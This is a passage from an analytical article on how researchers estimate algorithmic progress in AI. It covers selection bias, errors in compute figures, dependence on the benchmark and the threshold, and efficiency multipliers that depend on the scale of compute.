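The note also compares estimates of β from real data. Controlled experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, and a later replication attempt, gave about 0.37. The experimenters kept the algorithms fixed, so selection could not affect the result. Ho and colleagues' fit to released models gave 0.04. If selection explains the gap, models with better algorithms tended to have smaller datasets. The rate of progress is ĉ / β̂, so with Ho and colleagues' ĉ of 0.036, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would lower the implied data-efficiency gains from 90% a year to 10%.

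Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already attributed the gap to the scale of their models. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. Ho and colleagues also point out that their compute exponent of about 0.05 is close to the exponent of about 0.048 for loss in OpenAI's 2020 scaling experiments, which had no selection problem.

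The ninefold figure also conflicts with Whitfill's own equations. It corrects β̂ but not ĉ, although selection biases both. The total β̂(g + d̂) has to stay the same, so with a higher β, dataset growth explains more of the fall in loss. With β at 0.37, datasets growing by 12% a year would explain the entire fall. They grew far faster than that, so algorithms would have had to get worse. Selection therefore can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, at least in this simplified model. The theorem is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 2.7× a year, but the ninefold figure is a poor guide to the size of its error.

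### Comparing models that share a recipe

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of this problem by estimating the compute slope within model families. Models in a family use the same algorithms and data, so ε is about the same for all of them, and training compute within the family is not correlated with the quality of the methods.

The cost is that very few models remain. The three Llama families gave these results for the most capable models:

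| Family | Compute slope k | Yearly rise in b | Saving in compute per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

The slopes differ by less than a factor of two, but the savings differ by a factor of five, because a flatter slope raises the saving in two ways. Compute accounts for less of the gain in capability, so b, the measure of algorithmic quality, accounts for more. Each unit of b is also equivalent to more compute.

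Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why the slope for Llama 3.1 is so flat. They were more suspicious of that estimate than of the others but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the central estimate would be between 4× and 5× instead of 6×. When they included distilled models, they could add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose slope of 0.15 gave 8× a year. The central estimate across the four families was about 5×.

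Even models that share a recipe can differ in more than scale, because small and large models in the same family can be at different distances from the best balance between model size and data. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the amount a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss.

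### Errors in the compute figures

Researchers also have to estimate compute itself, and developers have disclosed little about it recently. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce, and list the compute of new models among the figures that AI companies could usefully publish. When a developer doesn't name its hardware, Epoch AI may have to infer it from the institution and the year, for example by assuming that Google used its then-current generation of chips. Such assumptions make a model look typical of its time, so they can hide the unusually efficient training runs that a study of algorithms is meant to detect.

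An overestimate of compute makes a model look inefficient, which may have happened with GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues took figures for large proprietary models from a third-party website, LifeArchitect.ai, and put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP. In their regression, model-specific effects lowered its score by 1.3 log-odds relative to Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period. Tenfold more compute raises a score by 0.79 log-odds, so if the compute figure is ten times too high, that error accounts for more than half of the apparent inefficiency. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose figures came from that website, scale remained the main source of progress among the best models.

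An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the estimated growth rate of A, but an error that changes over time biases it. Suppose compute estimates were accurate in 2024 but are only a third of the true values by 2026. Measured compute then grows too slowly by a factor of √3 (about 1.7) a year, so a true efficiency gain of 3× a year looks like 5.2×.

Random errors in the compute estimates also bias the result if the researcher uses those estimates to fit the slope. They spread the models out along the compute axis, which flattens the fitted line. Suppose the true slope is 0.168, compute among models of the same date has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and each compute estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of ten either way. A regression that includes the date would then find a slope of about 0.12. If capability rises 0.55 units a year and compute grows 5× a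 year, this error alone would raise the estimated efficiency gain from about 5× to about 18× a year.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on how training data is counted. Ho and colleagues measured data by dataset size and found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7× a year. When they instead counted every token a model saw, including repeats, and dropped about 90 models whose number of passes was unknown, the halving time fell to 3.5 months, or about 11× a year. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass for each, the halving time was 9.1 months.

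### What would identify the multiplier

The most direct solution is to run the missing experiments, in which a developer could train an old method and a new one at several levels of compute, with the same data and tests. Plotting the results against compute would give a line for each method. The slope of each line would show the effect of compute, and the horizontal distance between the lines would be the multiplier. Because the experimenter sets the compute, it can't depend on hidden quality. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran controlled experiments on key innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and could account for less than 10× of the estimated 22,000-fold gain at small scale.

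Whitfill also suggests finding an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use but is unrelated to the quality of their algorithms. An unexpected delay in a chip delivery might qualify if it forced a developer to train a smaller model with methods it had already chosen. Long-lasting export controls are a weaker candidate because a developer that expects to be short of chips has a reason to work harder on efficiency.

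## How the estimate changes with the benchmark and the capability level

The efficiency multiplier depends on which test is used and what score both methods have to reach. This would be true even in a perfect experiment that trained the old and new methods at every level of compute.

### Easy and hard targets on ImageNet

An early demonstration comes from image recognition, where Hernandez and Brown had measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how long the required compute took to halve for five top-1 accuracy targets on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which a network's first guess is right, and AlexNet scores about 63%. The last column of the table converts the halving times into yearly reductions in compute.

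| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time of required compute (months) | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The last row can't be a real rate of progress. The best networks trained on ImageNet alone had reached only about 87%, so few models can have passed 88%. A line fitted to a few models released close together can easily be far too steep.

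But the saving would probably rise with the target even if the data were perfect. As Erdil and Besiroglu explain, more compute can easily bring an old method up to an easy target, so little of the improvement is credited to algorithms. The same method might need unlimited compute to reach a hard target, and then almost all of the improvement is credited to algorithms.

For example, suppose an old method scores 50% with 10¹⁸ FLOP, and every tenfold increase in compute halves its distance from a ceiling of 70%. It scores 60% with 10¹⁹ FLOP and 65% with 10²⁰. A new method scores 60% with 10¹⁸ FLOP and approaches a ceiling of 80% in the same way. The new method needs 10 times less compute to score 60%, and about 38 times less to score 65%. No multiplier exists at 70%, because the old method never reaches that score.

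Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target accuracy by fitting a scaling law to all their models at once. They found that the required compute halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. They attributed part of this gap to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, but in their own table the halving time near AlexNet's level is already under eight months. Most of the gap must have come from other differences, such as which models each study used.

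Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that a fitted scaling law also has drawbacks: it in effect averages over all the targets, needs a lot of data, and assumes a particular shape for the relationship between compute and performance. Ho adds that the estimate also depends on the kind of performance measured. Language models' ability to predict text improved fairly steadily, while the length of text they could take in grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply after researchers introduced FlashAttention, a faster way to compute part of the transformer.

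### Loss and benchmark scores for language models

For language models, the closest equivalent to the AlexNet target is the loss that GPT-2 reached in 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach that loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5× a year, close to the 2.7× that Ho and colleagues found for loss in a much larger set of models.

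Even for a single narrow benchmark, the estimate depends on which improvements are counted. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a public competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. With the dataset and model size held constant, efficiency in operations improved by about 1.6× a year, or roughly 30-fold from 2019 to 2026. Better data and better use of it add roughly another factor of ten, bringing the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2× a year.

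Faster software might explain the remaining gap between 300 and 700. It shortens training without reducing the number of operations, and the same analysis estimates a speedup of about 2.25× between 2019 and 2024. Multiplying 300 by 2.25 gives 675, which is close to 700. The match may be luck, because the 2.25 is what remains after several rough estimates, and the true speedup could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

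The factor of ten for data also comes from a different test, which matched the small GPT-2's accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models pick the most sensible ending for a passage. The newer dataset may suit HellaSwag especially well. For the largest GPT-2, the saving on the same benchmark was only three- to fourfold.

Estimates from broader tests are mostly higher, at 2× to 5× a year on MMLU, about 3.5× on MMLU-Pro and 6× on the scale behind the ECI. These studies also differ in their models, dates and methods, so the choice of test is only one possible reason for the spread. Estimates also vary with the level of capability within a single scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's survey of the estimates for Epoch AI, gives a range of 2× to 400× a year for the version of the ECI study that tracked the least compute needed at each level.

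### Twelve thresholds on one index

The full results behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* show how unstable such estimates can be. At each threshold of the Artificial Analysis index, Aaron Scher also recalculated the rate after leaving out, one at a time, the models that had set a record for the least compute. The last column shows the resulting ranges.

| Score to reach | Saving per year | Record-setting models | Period | Range with one model left out |
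|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 9–22× |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 1.2–10,000,000× |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 8–13× |
| 20 | 9× | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 8–33× |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 50–320× |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 14–26× |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | Jan–Sep 2025 | 21–9,500× |
| 40 | 16× | 6 | Jan–Sep 2025 | 9–17,000× |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | Feb–Sep 2025 | 3,300–210,000× |
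| 50 | 2× | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 | – |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 | – |
| 60 | 6× | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 | – |

Unlike on ImageNet, the saving doesn't rise steadily with difficulty. The thresholds of 5, 15 and 20 each have more than two years of data and at least six record-setting models, and they give savings of roughly 9× to 16×. Most of the extreme values come from shorter periods or fewer models. Scher gave the top three thresholds no weight in the average because each had only two record-setting models, released within weeks of each other.

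The critic suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving Scher's result because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B was on trend and was not the most influential model at the threshold of 25, the only one where it set a record. The rate at 45 stayed very high without Grok 3, and the rates at 30, 35 and 40 were high although neither model set a record there. The critic accepted this, but still thought the weighted mean depended too much on Grok 3 and preferred the median.

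The last column of the table supports the critic more than this exchange suggests. The records for the thresholds of 35 and 40 both begin on 20 January 2025, four weeks before Grok 3 came out. Leaving out one model can raise the rate at either threshold from about 20× to many thousands, probably because Grok 3 then becomes the starting point. If so, the rate at these thresholds is about 20× only because another developer happened to reach them a few weeks before Grok 3 did.

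Missing data could have a similar effect at a threshold of 45. OpenAI's o1 would have reached that level before Grok 3, plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. Including it would have made the line less steep. The critic suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with models like Grok 3 and with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which would be more informative than an average of the two. Even so, the critic and Scher made similar predictions for a threshold of 65. The critic predicted that the required compute would fall about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher predicted 20-fold.

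### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's thresholds all measure catch-up rather than progress among the most capable models. Ho's 2024 note describes a similar distinction as two questions. How much less compute would, say, the algorithms of 2024 need to match the performance of 2020, and how much more would the algorithms of 2020 need to match the performance of 2024? People often treat the two answers as the same number.

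The compute a new method saves in matching the old method's score can be very different from the extra compute the old method would need to match the new one's. In the invented ImageNet example, suppose both methods get 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the old one scores 60% and the new one 70%. The new method could have scored 60% with a tenth of the compute, which is a catch-up saving of 10×. Effective compute depends instead on how much compute the old method would need to score 70%, and in this example no amount would be enough.

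Distillation also helps followers much more than leaders, because it lowers the compute needed to reach a level that a larger model has already reached. Epoch AI notes that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation doesn't let another run of that size reach a higher level.

To estimate when a small company or a criminal group could afford to train a model with a dangerous ability that today's best models have, a forecaster needs the catch-up rate for that ability. Estimating how capable the best models will be in 2028 requires the frontier rate. The published catch-up rates are easier to measure, but they are a poor substitute for the frontier rate.

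### Reasoning models on different tests

Comparing the same models on several tests shows more clearly how much the test matters, because the models' training compute, release dates and developers stay the same. Anson Ho and Arden Berg did this in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They paired reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had probably built them from, such as OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o.

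One estimate of o1's improvement over GPT-4o used an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute the curve would require for o1's score, divided by the compute used for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, the gain was about 9×, although the reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

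Ho and Berg repeated this for other models and for two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. The gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The compute gain from moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large reasoning budget was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH.

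Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection that had suitable pairs of models. If the score doesn't change, the compute-equivalent gain is 1×. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, or on a creative writing benchmark. OpenAI had also reported little improvement in personal writing and text editing.

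One likely reason is that a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, while judging a short story is much harder. GeoBench may also depend on how well a model understands images. Neither explanation always works, since reasoning models did better on VPCT, which also requires understanding images. Benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, so the share of real work that gained little from reasoning could well be higher than 10%.

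The size of the gain also depends on how long the model is allowed to think. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times more text, and Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. A forecaster who includes a 10× gain when calculating effective compute is therefore assuming a particular mix of benchmarks and amount of computation per answer.

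### Mathematics and software engineering

A broad index hides such differences because it gives each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, these numbers explain 81% of the variation in scores on average. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

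Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall ECI with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164.

Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 15 points for every tenfold increase. This slope gives a rough estimate of the multiplier if we assume the two models used the same amount of training compute. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead on the overall index would then make its methods e^(2/6.5), or about 1.4, times as efficient as those behind Claude Fable 5.1. If the same slope held for software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1's three-point lead there would make its methods 1.6 times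 as efficient as GPT-6 Astra's.

The slope may well differ between subjects, which would change the sizes of these two numbers but not which model is ahead. Someone forecasting when AI will take over most programming therefore needs a multiplier and a slope estimated from programming tests. If they used numbers fitted to the general index or to mathematics, they could get both the developer and the date wrong.

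### Stretching the capability scale

The shape of the capability scale also affects the estimate. Benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. In the ECI, the distances between models depend on an assumed S-shaped curve that relates capability to benchmark score. On any one benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. Another curve could space the models differently while keeping them in almost the same order.

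Changing the units of the capability score doesn't change the multiplier. If every score doubles, for example, the compute slope and the yearly gain both double. Stretching only part of the scale, however, can turn steady progress into an acceleration. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a model's time horizon grows exponentially with its score on their scale, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year is a straight line on that scale but a 7.6-fold yearly increase in time horizon.

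The choice of scale and tests therefore affects whether algorithms appear to be improving faster than before. When Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their capability scores, the best fit had a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. If compute grew 5× a year throughout and the compute slope stayed at 0.168, compute would explain 0.27 units a year in both periods. The rest implies these yearly growth rates for the multiplier:

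before: e^((0.352 − 0.27) / 0.168) = 1.6×

after: e^((0.689 − 0.27) / 0.168) = 12×

When the pace of capability gains doubles, estimated algorithmic progress thus rises from 1.6× to 12×. Compressing the upper half of the capability scale would remove the break in the trend without changing any model's rank. The break is also uncertain, because the same method falsely found one 38% of the time in simulated data with no acceleration.

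Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence of an acceleration by comparing how well several kinds of trend line predict later scores. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index all sped up, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. An index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, that index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers have concentrated their training, so they can't establish that progress sped up everywhere.

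Researchers can make their estimates less dependent on the benchmark's scale by comparing the compute of models with equal scores. Stretching the scale leaves those scores equal, so the ratio of the models' compute stays the same. Researchers who use a compute slope instead should estimate it from models about as capable as the ones whose progress they want to explain.

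## How the estimate changes with compute scale and the reference algorithm

Most estimates so far express the gain from better algorithms as a single multiplier, whatever the size of the training run. This is accurate only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Some of the biggest advances in language models seem to have saved proportionally more in large runs. If so, the multiplier rises whenever developers use more compute, even if nobody has invented a new method.

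### A multiplier that depends on compute

Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), where C is training compute. A model trained by the new method with C / f(C) compute performs as well as one trained by the old method with C. For example, if f(10²⁰) is 5, the new method needs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old method with 10²⁰.

On a plot of capability against log compute, f(C) is the horizontal distance between the two methods' scaling lines. If the lines are parallel, f is constant and a single A describes it, but if the new method's line is steeper, f grows with C.

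On the invented scale from earlier, the reference algorithm scores 100 at 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the new method still scores 105 at 10²⁴ FLOP but now gains 13 points for every tenfold increase.

| Compute used by the new method | Its score | Compute the old method would need | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 79 | 10²¹·⁹ | 0.8× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 105 | 10²⁴·⁵ | 3.2× |
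| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 10²⁷·¹ | 12.6× |

The new method is the same in every row. It is slightly worse than the old one at 10²² FLOP, so a researcher who tested it only at that scale would probably abandon it.

The two-step estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that better algorithms shift the line relating capability to compute without changing its slope, k. An appendix considers the possibility that they change the slope too. Checking this would require comparing capability gains at several fixed training budgets of very different sizes, and Ho, Denain and colleagues left this test for future work.

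For loss, the usual scaling law is a power law. Let E be the irreducible loss, as before, and let P, Q, p and q be constants:

old method: L − E = P / C^p

new method: L − E = Q / C^q

To find f(C), give the new method C / f(C) of compute and set the two losses equal:

Q / (C / f(C))^q = P / C^p

Solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = (P / Q)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

If the exponents p and q are equal, the exponent of C is zero and f is constant. If q is larger than p, f grows with compute as long as both power laws hold.

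C in this formula is the old method's compute, but forecasters usually know the new model's compute budget instead. The multiplier grows as that budget to the power q/p − 1, which is slightly faster than it grows with C.

### Small experiments on LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues measured these exponents by training three kinds of language model from scratch. The first was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was the standard design before the transformer. The second was a transformer close to the 2017 original, and the third was a modern transformer with a later activation function, normalisation, method of encoding word order and learning-rate schedule. The team trained each design in a range of sizes on the same web text and tuned its learning rate separately. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM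 had 20.5 million, so by the usual rule of thumb no run used much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP.

They also changed one component at a time in a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most changes saved little compute. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order, reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer gave the largest reduction, a factor of 1.87.

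The separate efficiency gains, including the one from switching from LSTM to transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 7.9× when they compared the modern transformer with the LSTM directly. They suspect the product is too high because components work best with others from the same period. In their analogy, a modern car with a Model T engine would run worse than a Model T, so testing the engine this way would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

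The size of the shortfall depends on how the gain is calculated. The 7.9× comes from scaling lines fitted to many runs, and individual training curves give 5.9×. For the four later changes alone, the separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the measured combined gain is 1.33× from the fitted lines and 2.7× from individual curves. The product overstates the total under both methods, so a forecaster shouldn't estimate progress by multiplying published improvements.

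Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other research for improvements they had not tested. They used 2× for mixture-of-experts models (in which only a few of many subnetworks process each token), 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the improvements they had tested, these give a total of about 76×, far below the 22,000× that the 2024 scaling-law study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

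The scaling experiments suggest where the rest might have come from. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer made the slope much steeper, while the four later changes barely altered it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

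These results agree with the formula. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the transformer needs about 27 times more compute to reach a loss of 4.4 than to reach 5.3. The exponent q/p − 1 is 0.093 / 0.067 − 1 = 0.39, so the gap would grow by a factor of 27^0.39, or about 3.6, from 7.9× to about 29×. At this rate, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute budget makes its advantage over the LSTM 2.4 times larger.

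### Extrapolating to 2023 budgets

A change in how developers divide compute between model size and data also seems to matter more at large scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. In Gundlach and colleagues' version of the two rules, a developer with 10²² FLOP would train a model with about 41 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, and one with about 5 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens under Chinchilla scaling.

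They calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's by assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. Their formula gives 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost 1× at 10¹⁹, 3.4× at 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. Because the multiplier falls and then rises, a difference in slope between two scaling lines can't fully explain it. Kaplan's mistake wasted almost no compute at some of the sizes developers could afford to test, which helps explain why it took two years to correct.

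To estimate total progress by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended all these lines to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Orders of magnitude | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, under Kaplan's rule | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 0.42 | 12% |
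| All changes | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.7× in the 2024 study. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes give a total gain of about 20×, or 1.3× a year.

These figures are from the current version of the paper. People still quote the first version, which gave a total of more than 20,000×, but for a larger compute budget of about 10²³ FLOP.

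The 3,360× estimate is much less certain than the experiments behind it. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objected that the first version was "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and the current version extrapolates about as far for transformers and further for LSTMs. The gain of 352× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP depends on the predicted performance of an LSTM trained with 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM in the experiments used.

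A small error in the slope produces a large error in the total over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000× they set out to explain, but it also includes estimates 40 times lower. In every variation, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total.

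The LSTM slope could be wrong because the LSTMs may not have been tuned well. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings at every size might narrow the gap. There is more reason to trust their transformer exponent of 0.093, which is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokenizer and similar data.

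The study also included no experiments on data. Other researchers think the training data helps determine the exponent, so better datasets could have steepened the lines too. The 3,360× estimate excludes the study's rough figures for data and tokenizers. The study covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

Gundlach and colleagues probably understate how much gains depend on scale, because they assume a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found in experiments that the advantage of these models over dense models, in which every parameter processes every token, grew with compute. Its fitted law predicts a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses 3.1% of its parameters for each token. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total estimated by Gundlach and colleagues from 3,360× to about 11,800×, although they consider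 the newest ways of scaling these models to be outside the period they studied.

### The same models measured against different baselines

When f varies with compute, the growth rate of the multiplier also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who releases a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, using the same recipe each time but increasing compute at the historical rate of 4.1× a year.

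The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the gap between the two designs widens as the compute budget grows. This amounts to an elevenfold improvement in algorithms over five years. The models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so using that baseline shows no improvement over the same period.

The 0% depends on the assumption that mixture of experts is worth 2× at every scale, which is doubtful. But the example holds without this assumption, because if the reference algorithm is the developer's own recipe, the multiplier is exactly 1 at every budget and growth is zero by definition.

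Both growth rates are correct, as long as forecasters combine each one with the compute slope of the same reference algorithm. Using the fitted exponents:

- Against LSTMs, effective compute grows by 4.1 × 1.63 = 6.7× a year. The LSTM exponent turns this into a fall of 1 − 6.7^(−0.067) = 12% a year in the loss above the irreducible level.
- Against dense transformers, effective compute grows by only 4.1× a year. The steeper transformer exponent gives 1 − 4.1^(−0.093) = 12% a year.

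A forecaster who took the growth rate from the LSTM comparison and the slope from modern transformers would predict a fall of 16%. That forecast counts the transformer's better scaling twice, once in the multiplier and once in the slope. The mistake is easy to make because estimates of the multiplier often cover a decade of models, while the most relevant slopes come from recent ones.

An old baseline can also lead forecasters to overestimate future progress. Efficiency relative to LSTMs could keep growing by 63% a year without developers improving on the methods they use today.

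### Gains that shrink with scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed dividing algorithmic advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. The first kind brings large gains in big runs but helps little, or even does harm, in small ones, while the second helps by similar amounts at every size.

They classified the transformer as compute-dependent. In the 2017 paper that introduced it, the smaller version matched or beat earlier translation systems with about 23 times less compute, and the larger version performed about as well as a combination of older models that had used 52 times more compute. From these results they estimated a gain of 20× to 50×. Gundlach and colleagues' lines give a larger gain, 77×, at 2017 compute budgets.

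They then trained small GPT-2-style models in two sizes for 50,000 steps each. They calculated the compute-equivalent gain by comparing how many steps the standard and altered models needed to reach the same loss. Multi-query attention and sparse attention are more efficient versions of the operation that lets a transformer relate each token to the others. Layer normalisation keeps the network's internal values in a stable range.

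| Change | Their classification | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

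Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their division, but the gains they call independent of compute fell sharply when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain almost halved. These gains therefore also depend on compute, and they shrink as it increases.

The results for the compute-dependent changes are also hard to interpret. At the larger size, both changes led to a lower final loss than the standard model's. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, that should mean a gain above 1×, yet they report gains slightly below 1×. The experiments are weak evidence for either kind of advance because they covered only two sizes and training stopped at about a twelfth of the usual number of steps.

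Other evidence suggests that some improvements fade as compute grows. Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research claiming that filtering training data helps small runs but does harm when compute is large enough. Developers presumably drop most such methods before training their largest models, so methods that scale well would be overrepresented in the history of the field.

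### When compute growth looks like algorithmic progress

If the most important methods help more at larger compute budgets, part of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress may come from growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical history in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. Suppose the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets. A researcher using LSTMs as the baseline would find a further tenfold gain in efficiency between 2018 and 2025, or 39% a year, even though algorithms did not improve after the switch.

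The fitted exponents suggest how large this effect could be. If the multiplier grows with the new model's budget to the power 0.39, compute growth of 4.1× a year multiplies it by 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, each year. At the current growth rate of 5× a year, the multiplier grows about 1.9× a year.

Subtracting this from the 2.7× a year in the 2024 scaling-law study would be wrong because that study compared each model with a curve fitted to all the models at once, not with an LSTM. A steeper slope for transformers could have affected its estimate of the compute slope, of yearly progress, or of both. The experiments make it plausible that compute growth accounts for a large part of the 2.7×, but they don't show how much.

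Forethought, a research organisation, used figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to compare actual progress with what would have happened if training runs had stayed the same size. As training compute grew, efficiency relative to LSTMs rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

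Ho thinks scale dependence matters but doubts that it explains everything. In February 2026, he wrote for Epoch AI that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods that improve only as compute budgets rise can't account for these gains, and he considers better data a more likely cause.

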